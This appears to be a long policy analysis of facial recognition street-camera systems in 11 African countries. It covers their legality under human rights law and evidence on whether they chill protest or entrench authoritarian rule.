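Most of the systems would probably fail the legality part of the three-part test, because few of the 11 countries have published rules on whom the police can look for with facial recognition, or where. Some uses could still pass, such as searching footage for a murder suspect. This is partly a prediction, since no court in the 11 countries appears to have ruled on facial recognition in street cameras. The closest decisions are from Britain, the European Court of Human Rights, and African cases about identity cards and phone tapping.

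### Where the test comes from

All 11 countries are parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty. Article 17 forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, has interpreted this to mean that any interference must be legal, necessary and proportionate.

The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights also binds all 11 countries, but does not mention privacy. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which oversees the charter, partly filled this gap with its *Declaration of principles on Freedom of Expression and Access to Information* (2019). Under Principle 9, a limit on rights must meet three conditions:

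1. A clear, precise and accessible law provides for it.
2. It serves a legitimate aim, such as national security or public order.
3. It is necessary and proportionate, meaning that it responds to a pressing need, is the least restrictive way to meet that need, and does more good than harm.

The commission wrote Principle 9 for freedom of expression and access to information, so the principle applies most directly when cameras discourage people from protesting. Principle 40 recognises a right to privacy but has no test of its own, so a government could argue that Principle 9 does not cover ordinary street surveillance. The declaration is also guidance rather than a treaty.

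National constitutions often provide a firmer basis. Article 31 of Kenya's constitution, for example, protects privacy, and Article 24 allows only limits that are set by law and justifiable in a democratic society. A judge must also consider whether the government could have used a less restrictive method.

The African Union's Malabo Convention on cyber security and data protection came into force in June 2023. Mauritius, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal and Zambia had ratified it by then. The convention lets governments process personal data for public security, but only under a law or regulation made after advice from the data protection authority.

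### Do cameras in public interfere with privacy?

The European Court of Human Rights accepts only a small part of the argument that nobody has privacy on a public street. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the court repeated that monitoring a public place with a camera that does not record is not in itself an interference with privacy, but that making a systematic or permanent record can be one. It had already found that police interfere with privacy by storing photographs that they could search with facial recognition.

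The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, goes further in guidelines that the court quoted. It treats a face search as a serious interference even if the software finds no match and immediately deletes the template.

None of this binds an African court. But safe city systems make recordings, so a government would struggle to deny any interference and would probably need to justify it.

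Wakabi emphasises that governments record and analyse faces without people's consent. The lack of consent helps to show an interference with privacy, but it cannot settle whether police use is lawful, because a wanted person would refuse if asked. Council of Europe guidelines advise public authorities not to rely on consent for facial recognition, because people are rarely free to refuse the state.

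### Is there an adequate law?

The government's best argument is that police already have a legal duty to prevent crime, that officers may watch and photograph people in public, and that the cameras are in plain view. South Wales Police made a similar argument in Britain and lost.

According to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors Press Summary* (2020), Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near South Wales Police's facial recognition cameras in Cardiff in December 2017 and March 2018. The software compared passing faces with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people and automatically deleted those that did not match. Bridges was not on the list, but argued that scanning his face had violated his right to privacy.

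In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal agreed that police may observe and photograph people in public. It rejected the comparison with ordinary CCTV because facial recognition was new and automated, used sensitive data, and scanned large numbers of people who were of no interest to the police. The court was prepared to accept that a more intrusive measure needs a more precise law.

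The judges found two main gaps, which they called the "who question" and the "where question". It was not clear who could be on a watchlist or what criteria determined where police could use the cameras. One watchlist category was "other persons where intelligence is required", which could cover anyone who interested the police.

South Wales Police operated under a data protection act, a national code on surveillance cameras and its own written policies, but these were not enough to make its surveillance lawful. A force with only general policing powers and unpublished internal procedures would fall further short of the same standard.

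However, the court accepted that published local policies can count as law if they limit officers' discretion, and it did not require a dedicated statute. The UK was still consulting on a legal framework for police facial recognition in February 2026, according to Privacy International (2026), a London-based campaign group. So the lack of a dedicated law in almost all of the 11 countries does not by itself make their systems unlawful. A short published policy with strict criteria for watchlists could fix much of the problem, but there is little sign that police in these countries have published one.

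### Is the aim legitimate?

Governments should easily show that they have a legitimate aim. Preventing crime and terrorism counts as one under every version of the test, and judges rarely look for a hidden aim. In *Glukhin*, the judges assumed that Russia was trying to prevent crime, although the offence was a peaceful one-man protest.

A government would lose on this point if there were proof that it bought its cameras to watch the opposition, but in most of the 11 countries the evidence about motives is too thin to show that. Judges are more likely to address the repurposing of cameras under the necessity test, by asking whether police needed to use them on a particular person.

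### Is the system necessary and proportionate?

*Bridges* is again the Kenyan government's best case. Although South Wales Police lost on legality, the Court of Appeal found its use of facial recognition proportionate, because the potential benefits were great and the impact on Bridges was minor. The government could argue that a passer-by in Nairobi suffers no more than Bridges did, and that al-Shabaab is a greater danger than anything the police faced in Cardiff.

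But the Welsh system was much smaller. It scanned an estimated 500,000 faces in about 50 deployments. The hypothetical city with 5,000 cameras described earlier would scan 10 million a day, 20 times the Welsh total. The judges also considered it crucial that the system almost instantly deleted the data of people not on the watchlist. It is unclear whether any of the 11 African systems does this.

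Whether a system is lawful depends largely on whether a court considers its effect on one person or on the whole city. The British judges weighed the impact on Bridges alone. The European Data Protection Board considers an interference more serious when it affects a significant part of the population. It also wants governments to consider alternatives such as more staff, more frequent patrols and better street lighting. A city-wide network might pass the British version of the test but would probably fail the board's.

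The lack of good evidence that the cameras reduce crime matters more in the legal argument than in the debate about crime, because the state has to justify interfering with people's rights. Governments also weakened their position by not assessing the risks to human rights in advance. In *Bridges*, the police lost partly because their assessment wrongly assumed that nobody's privacy rights would be infringed, and a government with no assessment would have even less to present in court.

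Wakabi told CIVICUS that large-scale surveillance of this kind is not legal, necessary or proportionate. His claim about legality is well supported. It would be more accurate to say that governments have not shown the surveillance to be necessary or proportionate, and that whether it is depends on the use. Searching recorded footage for the gunmen who shot at Uganda's transport minister in 2021 is easy to defend. Permanently scanning every passer-by for people on a long, secret watchlist is much harder to defend, and using the system to find peaceful protesters is even harder.

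### A protester on the Moscow metro

*Glukhin* shows how judges treat that last use. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure holding a protest banner. Police found photographs and a video of the protest on the messaging service Telegram and identified him in less than two days. They collected footage from three stations and arrested him on the metro several days later. A court convicted him of failing to notify the authorities of a solo demonstration.

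Glukhin could not prove that the police had used facial recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use or tell him about it. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that they had, because they had identified him quickly without explaining how and the government had not denied using the software. If African courts took the same approach, people in Uganda or Kenya who suspect that a camera led the police to them could win with good circumstantial evidence, without access to the command centre's logs.

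Russia had a legal basis for the cameras, including a decree that provided for facial recognition on the metro. But the judges strongly doubted that its law was good enough. The law did not limit the situations in which police could use the software or the people they could target, and the government could not point to any rules on authorisation, supervision or remedies.

The judges wrote that live facial recognition needs the highest level of justification. They found no "pressing social need" to use it against a peaceful protester, according to inimoigustegiid.ee's *Glukhin v. Russia*, a page from an Estonian guide to human rights. They also warned that such use could discourage others from protesting. The court found that Russia had violated the protester's rights to privacy and freedom of expression, but by then Russia had left the European human rights system and was unlikely to comply.

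### What the 11 countries' laws cover

Ten of the 11 countries have a general data protection law, but most of these laws give police and security agencies broad exceptions. The table shows the position in mid-2025, when Mozambique and Senegal were working on new laws. "None known" means no known rule specifically on police cameras in public places.

| Country | Data protection law | Treatment of security data | Rule on public cameras | Where to complain |
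|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | Law 18-07 (2018) | Defence and national security excluded | Presidential decree (2015) | National data protection authority |
| Egypt | Law 151 (2020) | Security agencies' data excluded | None known | Personal Data Protection Centre |
| Kenya | Data Protection Act (2019) | Exempt if necessary for national security | None known | Data Commissioner, who can order compensation |
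| Mauritius | Data Protection Act (2017) | Prime minister can certify an exemption | Regulator's guidelines | Data Protection Commissioner, then a tribunal |
| Mozambique | No general law | No general rule | None known | Courts or ombudsman |
| Nigeria | Data Protection Act (2023) | Exempt from most duties, as is crime prevention | None known | Data Protection Commission or courts |
| Rwanda | Law 058 (2021) | Official duties can replace consent | None known | National Cyber Security Authority |
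| Senegal | Law 2008-12 (2008) | Covered, with exceptions | None known | Personal data commission |
| Uganda | Data Protection and Privacy Act (2019) | Consent not required | None known | Personal Data Protection Office |
| Zambia | Data Protection Act (2021) | Exempt from parts of the law | Bill announced | Data Protection Commissioner |
| Zimbabwe | Cyber and Data Protection Act (2021) | Security laws can justify using sensitive data | None known | Telecommunications regulator |

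IDS found that almost all of the countries lack a dedicated law, but Biometric Update does not name any exceptions. Algeria is the most likely one, because a 2015 presidential decree sets general rules for its national video surveillance system. Such a decree is a weaker check than an act of parliament, since the government that runs the cameras also writes the rules.

Zambia's previous government announced a bill on CCTV because no law covered cameras in public or private places, according to the digital rights network APC. It is unclear what happened to the bill.

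Wakabi goes further than the finding about dedicated laws and says none of the 11 has a legal framework able to balance security with human rights. Both claims can be true because a dedicated law can still be a bad one. According to CMS, Bulelani Jili has warned that governments often use legislation to legitimise surveillance. Russia's decree on the metro cameras is an example.

### National security as a justification

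Governments can cite national security to exempt a surveillance system from data protection law, keep contracts secret, and discourage judges from asking questions.

The exemptions vary in breadth. Egypt's is among the broadest because its definition of national security authorities includes the interior ministry, which runs the police. So a complaint to the regulator about police footage would probably fall outside the law. In Mauritius, a certificate from the prime minister is conclusive evidence that national security requires an exemption. Kenya's exemption is narrower. It covers processing only if it is "necessary" for national security or the public interest, so a court could at least ask whether a particular search was necessary.

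Some secrecy is reasonable. Publishing the names on a terrorism watchlist would warn the suspects, and publishing every camera's exact position might help a criminal plan a route. But the price of a system, the number of people on its watchlist and the rules for adding people reveal much less. Under the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights declaration, a government can withhold information only if the harm from releasing it outweighs the public interest in releasing it. If only part of a document is sensitive, the government should release the rest. The refusal to show Mauritius's auditors the full Safe City leases is hard to reconcile with these principles.

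The declaration also requires a judge to authorise targeted surveillance in advance, but this rule covers communications, not street cameras. British law similarly requires authorisation under a special act for secret surveillance, but the Court of Appeal noted that openly used facial recognition does not need it. Using street cameras without a judge's approval is therefore not unique to Africa.

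The distinction made more sense when cameras only recorded. People who see a camera on a pole cannot tell whether an officer is searching the stored footage for their face.

Requiring a judge's approval would not guarantee that agencies complied. The governments in the network's 2021 legal review carried out mass surveillance that broke their own surveillance laws, according to the Institute of Development Studies' *State surveillance of citizens going unchecked across Africa* (2021).

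### Why complaints rarely lead anywhere

The IDS researchers found that all 11 countries "currently fail to provide adequate mechanisms" for redress when smart surveillance goes wrong or officials abuse it, according to ADF Magazine. People in most of these countries can complain to a regulator, so the finding must be about whether complaints lead to redress.

Suppose the software wrongly matches a woman in Kampala with a wanted person, and the police hold her overnight. To get a remedy, she would need to:

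1. find out that a face match led to the arrest;
2. obtain the alert, the two images and the search log;
3. take these to a regulator or court that is independent of the police;
4. win an order for compensation or for the removal of her picture from the system.

She might not get past the first step, because the officers don't have to mention the camera. The third step is also difficult in several countries. Uganda's data protection office is part of the government's information technology agency, and Rwanda's regulator is its national cyber security agency. Kenya's system looks the best as written in law, since the commissioner can order compensation and the complainant can appeal to the High Court. But a claim of national security could stop a complaint there.

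The declaration recommends telling people about surveillance of their communications within a reasonable time after it ends. A similar rule for face searches would help with the first two steps in the example. The police could delay the notice while an investigation was under way.

### African rulings on biometrics and surveillance

Kenya's High Court considered related questions in January 2020, in a case about a national biometric identity system. The judges allowed the project to go ahead only if the government first adopted a comprehensive regulatory framework, and they barred it from collecting DNA and location data. In October 2021 another High Court judge halted the rollout of the identity cards because the government had not assessed the data protection risks. The judge applied the 2019 Data Protection Act even though the government had begun collecting the data before the act was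 in force.

Anyone challenging Nairobi's cameras could use both rulings. The cameras, like the identity system, process biometric data without detailed rules and were in use before the act. The government could reply that identity registration is compulsory, whereas facial recognition on the street takes only a moment and most people don't have to do anything.

In Mauritius, the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the government could require fingerprints for a new identity card but could not keep them indefinitely in a central database. In 2021, the UN Human Rights Committee found that the card still violated the right to privacy under Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, because Mauritius had not shown that it adequately protected the fingerprints stored on the card. The committee expected the government to explain its safeguards. Governments that keep their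 camera contracts secret would find that difficult. The committee's findings are not binding in the way a court judgment is.

South Africa's Constitutional Court has applied the legality requirement most strictly. In 2021 it ruled the state's bulk interception of communications unlawful because no law authorised it. The court also found the country's interception law defective, partly because the law did not require anyone to tell people afterwards that the state had spied on them. Both findings could apply to a camera network, but courts in the 11 countries do not have to follow South African decisions.

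### How the EU limits live facial recognition

The EU's AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Article 5 allows it if it is strictly necessary for:

- finding missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a real threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding a suspect in a listed serious crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

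An EU country must pass its own law before its police can use an exception. The police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and get approval for each use from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval, but must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, the police must stop and delete the data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that two qualified people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it.

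The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the restrictions on live facial recognition remain in place.

Some African uses would fit the exceptions. Police in Maputo could look for a kidnapping victim, and police in Nairobi could respond to a credible threat of an al-Shabaab attack. But each use would need limits on duration, area and the people involved, so a permanent search across a whole city would be illegal.

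The ban does not cover searches of recorded footage after a significant delay, which is probably how Ugandan police found many of the people they arrested after the November 2020 protests. The act treats such systems as "high-risk", so they are legal but must meet stricter requirements. According to Biometric Update's *EU pushes AI Act deadlines for high-risk systems, including biometrics*, the provisional deal on the amendments moved the deadline for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

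Europe has a national security gap too, because the act exempts systems used only for defence or national security. The European Data Protection Board wanted a complete ban on identifying people remotely in public, saying the practice had no place in a democratic society. The act's exceptions are a compromise between that position and what police forces wanted.

The act does not apply to an African police force using cameras in its own country. It also appears to let a European company sell that force a live facial recognition system that police in the EU could not lawfully use in the same way.

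## Do the cameras deter protest, journalism and activism?

Fear of surveillance has made some activists and journalists in Uganda and Zimbabwe more cautious, but nobody appears to have measured how much street cameras contribute to this in any of the 11 countries. The closest measurement comes from China, where cameras seem to keep protests off nearby streets without reducing the total number across the city. However, Chinese cities with more facial recognition have fewer protests.

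### How a chilling effect works

A chilling effect occurs when someone changes what they do because they think the police may be watching and expect to be punished later. Suppose a nurse at a public hospital is thinking of joining a legal march, and would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing her job over it. If she believes that cameras along the route raise the chance to 1 in 50, she may stay at home, even though nobody has threatened her.

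Deterrence depends more on what people believe about the cameras than on what the cameras can do. Even a broken camera can deter anyone who thinks it works. People aren't deterred by cameras they don't know about, so governments that want to discourage critics have a reason to advertise their surveillance. *‘I started seeing shadows everywhere’* (Stevens, Fussey and colleagues, 2023) describes how Zimbabwean police confronted activists with their own social media posts. In 2007 the state secretly filmed the bedroom of Pius Ncube, a Catholic archbishop who criticised the government, and the footage appeared on prime-time news. Ncube resigned and stopped commenting on politics. Uganda's government announced in November 2020 that it would use cameras to find "rioters", which may also have frightened people who had only marched.

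Some deterrence is legitimate. The fear that keeps a nurse away from a protest might also stop someone from burning down a shop, and preventing such crimes is one purpose of the cameras.

### Why it is hard to measure

If 5,000 people join a march that would otherwise have drawn 6,000, nothing records the missing 1,000. The legal scholar Daniel Solove, quoted in *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (Murray, Fussey and colleagues, 2023), pointed out that if courts accept people's word that surveillance deterred them, anyone can make the claim, but if courts demand proof, there will often be none. American courts have dismissed such claims as "subjective" or "too speculative", according to Stevens and colleagues.

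The effect of cameras is even harder to isolate, because the same people may also fear informers, phone tapping and police bullets. A good test would compare protest turnout in similar districts where a government installed cameras at different times. No one seems to have done this in Africa.

### What the IDS researchers report

Shinn (2026) writes in *Chinese Artificial Intelligence Surveillance in 11 African Countries* that the report finds a chilling effect on journalists and ordinary citizens. Wakabi told CIVICUS that activists and journalists are less willing to attend protests because they fear arrest or reprisals afterwards, and that they censor themselves. Wakabi added that civil society organisations are more worried about risks to their members and partners.

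Wakabi gave no figures and named no organisation, but is well placed to hear about such worries because CIPESA works with these groups. Anxiety doesn't always change behaviour. A worried organisation might cancel a protest, or hold it and tell people to leave their phones at home.

Yosr Jouini's claim that the mere possibility of being caught on camera and arrested keeps Algerians from protesting also needs evidence. The Hirak marches continued almost every Friday for a year, until the pandemic stopped them in March 2020. They resumed in February 2021, but within months the authorities suppressed them with bans and arrests. The pandemic and the arrests could by themselves explain why the protests stopped, although fear of being identified may have discouraged some people from returning.

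### Interviews with activists

Murray and colleagues interviewed 44 people, 32 in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe. They were opposition members, human rights defenders, civil society leaders and journalists who had experienced government surveillance or strongly suspected it. Most reported similar effects in both countries:

- They censored themselves. One Ugandan said that broadcasters had asked for a milder tone on television, and "now I have to talk in parables".
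- People avoided anyone they thought the state was watching. Another Ugandan said that even embassies kept contact to a minimum.
- They trusted each other less, which made it harder to organise. A Zimbabwean activist described giving up large demonstrations for small ones among trusted friends.

Stevens and colleagues also report on 12 interviews in Zimbabwe, including one with a state security agent. These seem to be the same 12 interviews, because several quotations appear in both articles, so the two studies should not count as separate confirmation.

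The interviews are good evidence that surveillance changes what some activists do. They cannot show how common this is, because the researchers chose to interview people who had been watched or thought they had. The sample could also understate the harm, since it is likely to miss people who gave up activism. Several potential interviewees in Zimbabwe declined or did not reply, perhaps for the same reason.

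The interviews also provide little evidence about street cameras. The activists quoted mostly talk about informers, phones and social media. In Zimbabwe, informers are often cheaper than technical surveillance, and they can join a private WhatsApp group and pass on its messages despite the encryption. Murray and colleagues think it would be "untenable" to separate the effects of one technique, because people experience them together. That is a reasonable way to study activists' lives, but a government or court cannot use the interviews to determine what would change if the cameras were removed.

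CIPESA's 2025 study covered 14 countries, including eight of the 11 in the IDS report. Researchers reviewed literature and interviewed selected people from government, business, universities, the media and civil society. They concluded that unchecked AI surveillance, together with opaque moderation of online content, has a chilling effect on expression and assembly. This conclusion combines two different causes and does not estimate the effect of either.

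None of this research is fully independent of the IDS report. Wakabi co-wrote the article by Murray and colleagues and helped edit CIPESA's study, for which Jouini researched Tunisia.

### Experiments on surveillance

Stronger evidence that surveillance causes the change comes from outside Africa. Researchers compared internet use before and after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US government in 2013. People became less likely to look up subjects that might seem suspicious, according to Murray and colleagues. In experiments, participants reminded of government surveillance were less willing to share opinions they thought were unpopular.

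*The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* (Xu, 2023) reports an experiment with over 500 students at two Chinese universities. Each student read about digital surveillance, surveillance by people, or no surveillance, in connection with a campus issue. Both kinds of surveillance made students less willing to express political views or protest. They also made students expect fewer others to take part, which seemed to explain much of the fall in willingness to protest. Cameras could therefore deter people who aren't afraid of them but expect others to be.

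The students reported what they would do, but they may act differently in practice. Xu argues that the effect should be stronger in the general population, because students are the group most active in protests. But it could be weaker, since surveillance cannot deter people who would never have protested.

Xu also used a national survey of nearly 11,000 people that was under way when explosions killed 173 people in the port of Tianjin in August 2015. Online surveillance and censorship rose sharply afterwards. People interviewed just after the explosions had less confidence in free speech and in petitioning the government than those interviewed just before. The disaster itself might have caused this difference, but people also felt less secure in provinces with greater surveillance capacity, which supports Xu's explanation. But the surveillance was online, so this is only indirect evidence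 about street cameras.

Students in the experiment objected less to digital surveillance than to surveillance by people. Digital surveillance did little damage to their trust in each other and had no clear effect on how legitimate they considered the government. This may help explain Heidi Swart's remark to ADF Magazine that there seems to be "sort of an acceptance by the public" of cameras in Africa, though people who accept cameras can still avoid protesting in front of them.

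### Evidence on cameras in the street

A few accounts concern a particular camera. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes a Brooklyn imam as saying that people prayed at home because of a police camera outside the mosque. His account is second-hand, and New York's Muslims also had reason to fear informers.

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper presented at a conference in August 2026, has the most direct measurements. The researchers used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images from 577,637 places in China. They compared the results with the locations of 136,330 protests and records of which cities had bought facial recognition.

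The most heavily monitored places had fewer protests, but the effect extended only about 200 metres. Some protests seem to have moved to places 200 to 400 metres away. More cameras did not reliably reduce a city's total number of protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras.

The researchers explain this by distinguishing two effects. Visible cameras have a chilling effect in the usual sense, making people careful about where they protest. Facial recognition lets the authorities identify organisers and stop them before a protest grows, which is a form of repression that can work even if nobody is afraid.

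The link between facial recognition and fewer protests might have other causes, because a city that buys the software may also have more police, better informers or stricter censorship. China also has far more cameras and much better identity records than most of the 11 countries. An average city on Senegal's network has fewer than 40 cameras, which would cover at most about 5 square kilometres if they affected protests within the same distance. Even a small effect on where people protest could matter, though, if it kept a demonstration away from a parliament or presidential palace, where it would attract more attention.

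### Large protests despite the cameras

The main objection to the claim of a chilling effect is that huge crowds protested in Kenya in 2024 and 2025 and in Mozambique after the October 2024 election. This is strong evidence that cameras do not prevent mass protest, but they may still have deterred some people from joining.

Mozambique is a poor test of whether cameras deter protest, because its cameras may not have been working and many of the protests were far from them. People willing to risk being shot by the police are also unlikely to stay at home because of a camera.

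One of three common replies to the objection is that protesters wear masks, so they can fear the cameras and still turn out. Privacy International's *Facial recognition changes protests* describes students on university campuses covering their faces with masks and keffiyehs to avoid identification. A keffiyeh is also a political symbol and a mask helps against tear gas, so covered faces alone do not prove that people fear cameras. The example also comes from outside Africa and does not show how many Kenyans or Mozambicans covered their faces for this reason.

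Another reply is that people feel safe in a large crowd. If the police can arrest 200 people on the day, each person's risk is 1 in 5 in a crowd of 1,000 but only 1 in 100 in a crowd of 20,000. Cameras could therefore deter small protests much more than large ones. But they could also make large crowds less safe by allowing arrests after the protest. If the police identify people from footage and arrest another 200 a week for nine weeks, the risk in the larger crowd rises to 1 in 10. In *An end to privacy*, Loucaides uses cases from Russia, India and Iran to argue that safety in numbers is disappearing. That argument goes too far for countries where many cameras are broken or the police have few stored photos to search.

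Xu's finding about expected turnout supports the idea of safety in numbers, but expecting a bigger crowd can also make people less likely to protest. *Free-Riding for Future* (Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert, 2021) studied 1,510 potential climate protesters in Germany's four largest cities. Some of them, chosen at random, received information that changed how many others they expected to attend. Each percentage point increase in expected turnout made the average person 0.67 percentage points less likely to go, presumably because they felt less needed. Safety in numbers probably matters more where protesters fear arrest, as in Uganda, than at a legal climate march in Germany.

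The third reply, which has the best support, is that the fear falls mainly on organisers, after the crowd has gone home. In the US, police in Phoenix used cameras, number plate readers and drones to follow the leaders of a peaceful protest for hours, waiting for a pretext to arrest them, according to ICNL, a legal organisation that works on civil society. The abductions of Kenyan activists that CMS mentions also fit this pattern, but cameras may have played no part in them. Protests in Kenya also resumed after the first abductions, so either the abductions did not deter enough people or new organisers replaced those who had stopped.

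### Who is most affected?

Surveillance in general affects people who oppose the government most, because they are more likely to be watched and have more to lose. They can also lose work and friends because of it. After one Zimbabwean activist was abducted, companies and other organisations stopped working with the activist's group for fear that the state would treat them as enemies too. Another activist discovered that an intimate partner was a state agent, and said that such cases had scared off other women who were new to activism.

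Street cameras probably affect lesser-known people more than famous opposition leaders, who gain little by avoiding them because the police already know their faces and addresses. A local organiser, a civil servant at an opposition rally or a journalist's confidential source has more anonymity to lose. Some Zimbabweans in government and business already send information to a better-known activist to publish because they are afraid to speak openly. They might be equally reluctant to meet a reporter in a street with cameras.

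The claim that the cameras deter journalists is mostly inferred from other kinds of surveillance. Unwanted Witness found that surveillance and spyware were intimidating journalists and activists in seven African countries, four of them in the IDS report. Stevens and colleagues cite research in which Zimbabwean journalists said that a law requiring phone companies to keep communications data had limited their access to sources. Neither finding shows the effect of street cameras alone.

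People with other reasons to hide their movements may also be at risk. Sunman and Da Vinha (2025), in *The Peril of Smart Cities for Queer Rights in Africa*, argue that cameras could expose queer people in countries that criminalise homosexuality. A record of visits to a particular bar or clinic could expose someone, but they give no case of this happening. In their example from Uganda, they also confuse the cameras with the interception of opposition leaders' messages.

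There is less evidence that cameras change the behaviour of people who are not politically active. *Demand for civic space holds strong across Africa*, by Okello and Appiah, reports that most people felt "completely" free to say what they think in only 13 of the 38 African countries surveyed in 2024 and 2025. Perceived freedom of speech had fallen over the previous decade. Governments were installing cameras during that time, but many were also arresting critics and shutting down the internet, which could easily have had a larger effect.

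## Do the systems make governments more authoritarian?

Facial recognition probably helps already authoritarian governments suppress protest, but there is no good evidence that street cameras have made any of the 11 countries less democratic. The best study of facial recognition and protest is about China, and the best studies that cover Africa mostly measure repression online.

### The argument in steps

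According to Biometric Update, the IDS researchers warn that countries with these systems risk "collapsing into digital authoritarianism" unless they quickly adopt safeguards. For that to happen, four things would have to be true:

1. The systems make it easier to identify opponents.
2. Governments that face few checks use them for that purpose.
3. The opposition becomes weaker as a result.
4. Elections, courts and parliaments then constrain rulers less.

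The whole sequence is less likely than any single step. If each step had a 70% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four happening would be 24%.

The technology can identify people, at least where the cameras work and the police have photos to search. Ugandan police said they used it after protests, and a Senegalese academic says Senegal's security forces did too. The South China Morning Post reports that the researchers call such use frequent, but the published cases are too few to show how common it is. Nobody appears to have shown that the cameras weakened an opposition party, court or parliament in any of the 11 countries.

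### Which comes first?

Governments that already repress their opponents may be more likely to buy the systems. Suppose a president who fears losing the next election jails organisers, closes a newspaper and buys 2,000 cameras. The country's democracy score then falls. A researcher comparing the score before and after the purchase might blame the cameras, even though the score would have fallen without them.

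Yoweri Museveni had been president of Uganda for 33 years when the government bought Huawei's cameras in 2019, so the cameras can't explain how he came to dominate the country's politics. They may have helped him stay in power since then, but nobody knows how the 2021 and 2026 elections would have gone without them.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) partly avoided this problem. They combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost 3 million government contracts. Police bought more facial recognition in the three months after local unrest, so a simple comparison of places with and without the software could make it look as if the software caused protests.

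The researchers used the weather instead, because it affects whether people protest and the police cannot control it:

1. They predicted how much unrest each area would have from its weather and from whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day.
2. They compared how much unrest actually rose in favourable weather in areas where police had bought a lot of facial recognition and areas where they had bought little.

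Favourable weather increased unrest less where police had more facial recognition software. An increase of one standard deviation in the software, a common measure of how much areas differ, reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter. When police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half. Cameras alone made no clear difference. Facial recognition bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools, didn't either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run local governments that like new technology.

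The estimate for facial recognition is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost no effect to a reduction of about half. Police forces also chose how much to buy, and those that bought more may have had better informers or harsher prosecutors. Beraja and colleagues do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

This study of China is still the best evidence that facial recognition can weaken opposition on the streets. It is less informative about the 11 African countries, because it is often unclear whether their cameras recognise faces. If the Chinese result applies there, the many cameras that only record may do little to suppress protest. The study also can't show whether facial recognition makes a country less democratic, because China was already a one-party state.

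### Who buys surveillance AI, and when?

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), Beraja, Kao and colleagues collected data on 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, and the US was second with 215. The researchers then divided the 100 largest economies into mature democracies and a second group of autocracies and weak democracies.

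Autocracies and weak democracies made fewer deals on average than mature democracies (8.5 against 18.2), but more with China (2.2 against 1.6). After allowing for income, distance and trade in other advanced technologies, the researchers found that China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, a pattern they did not find in American exports.

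This seems to conflict with Jili's observation that a country's type of government poorly predicts whether it buys Chinese surveillance technology. Both could be right, because a tendency across 100 countries may not predict what any one of them will do. The 11 African buyers include Mauritius as well as Egypt.

Autocracies and weak democracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import surveillance AI from China in a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher. The estimate is barely statistically significant by the usual standard, but imports had not been rising in the years before the unrest, and mature democracies did not respond in the same way. Governments in political trouble therefore seem more likely to buy these systems, which makes it misleading to compare countries before and after they buy them.

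Autocracies and weak democracies that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest also had larger declines in the quality of their elections. The researchers do not think this shows that the imports caused the declines. A government's decision to tighten its control could explain both the imports and the declines. Two other findings support that explanation. Importing surveillance AI from the US during unrest was associated with a similar decline, though that estimate is less certain, and imports of Chinese weapons also rose in years of unrest.

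Only one of the 21 countries that imported the most during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. This is the most direct evidence on whether the technology keeps authoritarian governments in power, but it is weak. If imports made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 11% of the time. The heaviest importers may also have been the governments least willing to give up power.

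### Huawei projects and repression

In *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, Carter and Carter studied 153 Huawei projects, together worth about $1.6 billion, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. For each country that received a project, they used data from countries without one to estimate how repression would otherwise have developed. They attribute the difference between that estimate and the actual level of repression to Huawei.

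Carter and Carter measured repression using expert ratings from V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden that scores democracy around the world. In autocracies, Huawei projects increased website blocking, internet shutdowns and social media monitoring, each by 20–25% of the gap between the average autocracy and the average democracy. Arrests for online posts rose by about 10% of that gap. The projects had no clear effect in democracies, which Carter and Carter attribute to courts, independent media and civil society.

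The experts may have simply assumed that countries with more Chinese involvement were more repressive. But Chinese aid and weapons had no similar effect on their ratings, which makes this less likely.

*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2022), an earlier paper on Africa, found that autocracies had received 81% of the value of Huawei's projects on the continent. It also tested whether governments had increased digital repression before turning to Huawei, and found no sign that they had. The projects had essentially no effect on large-scale repression, such as violence against protesters.

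It would be a mistake to apply these results directly to street cameras, for several reasons:

- The projects were mostly telecommunications equipment, and the researchers could not separate out the safe city systems.
- Three of the four outcomes concern control of the internet, and a street camera cannot block a website.
- The data end in 2017, before the large purchases in Uganda, Mauritius and Senegal.
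- The data leave out ZTE, which built the systems in Nigeria and Zambia.

The finding that Huawei's projects did no clear harm in African democracies is also based on few cases. Only five of these democracies received $500,000 or more in a single year.

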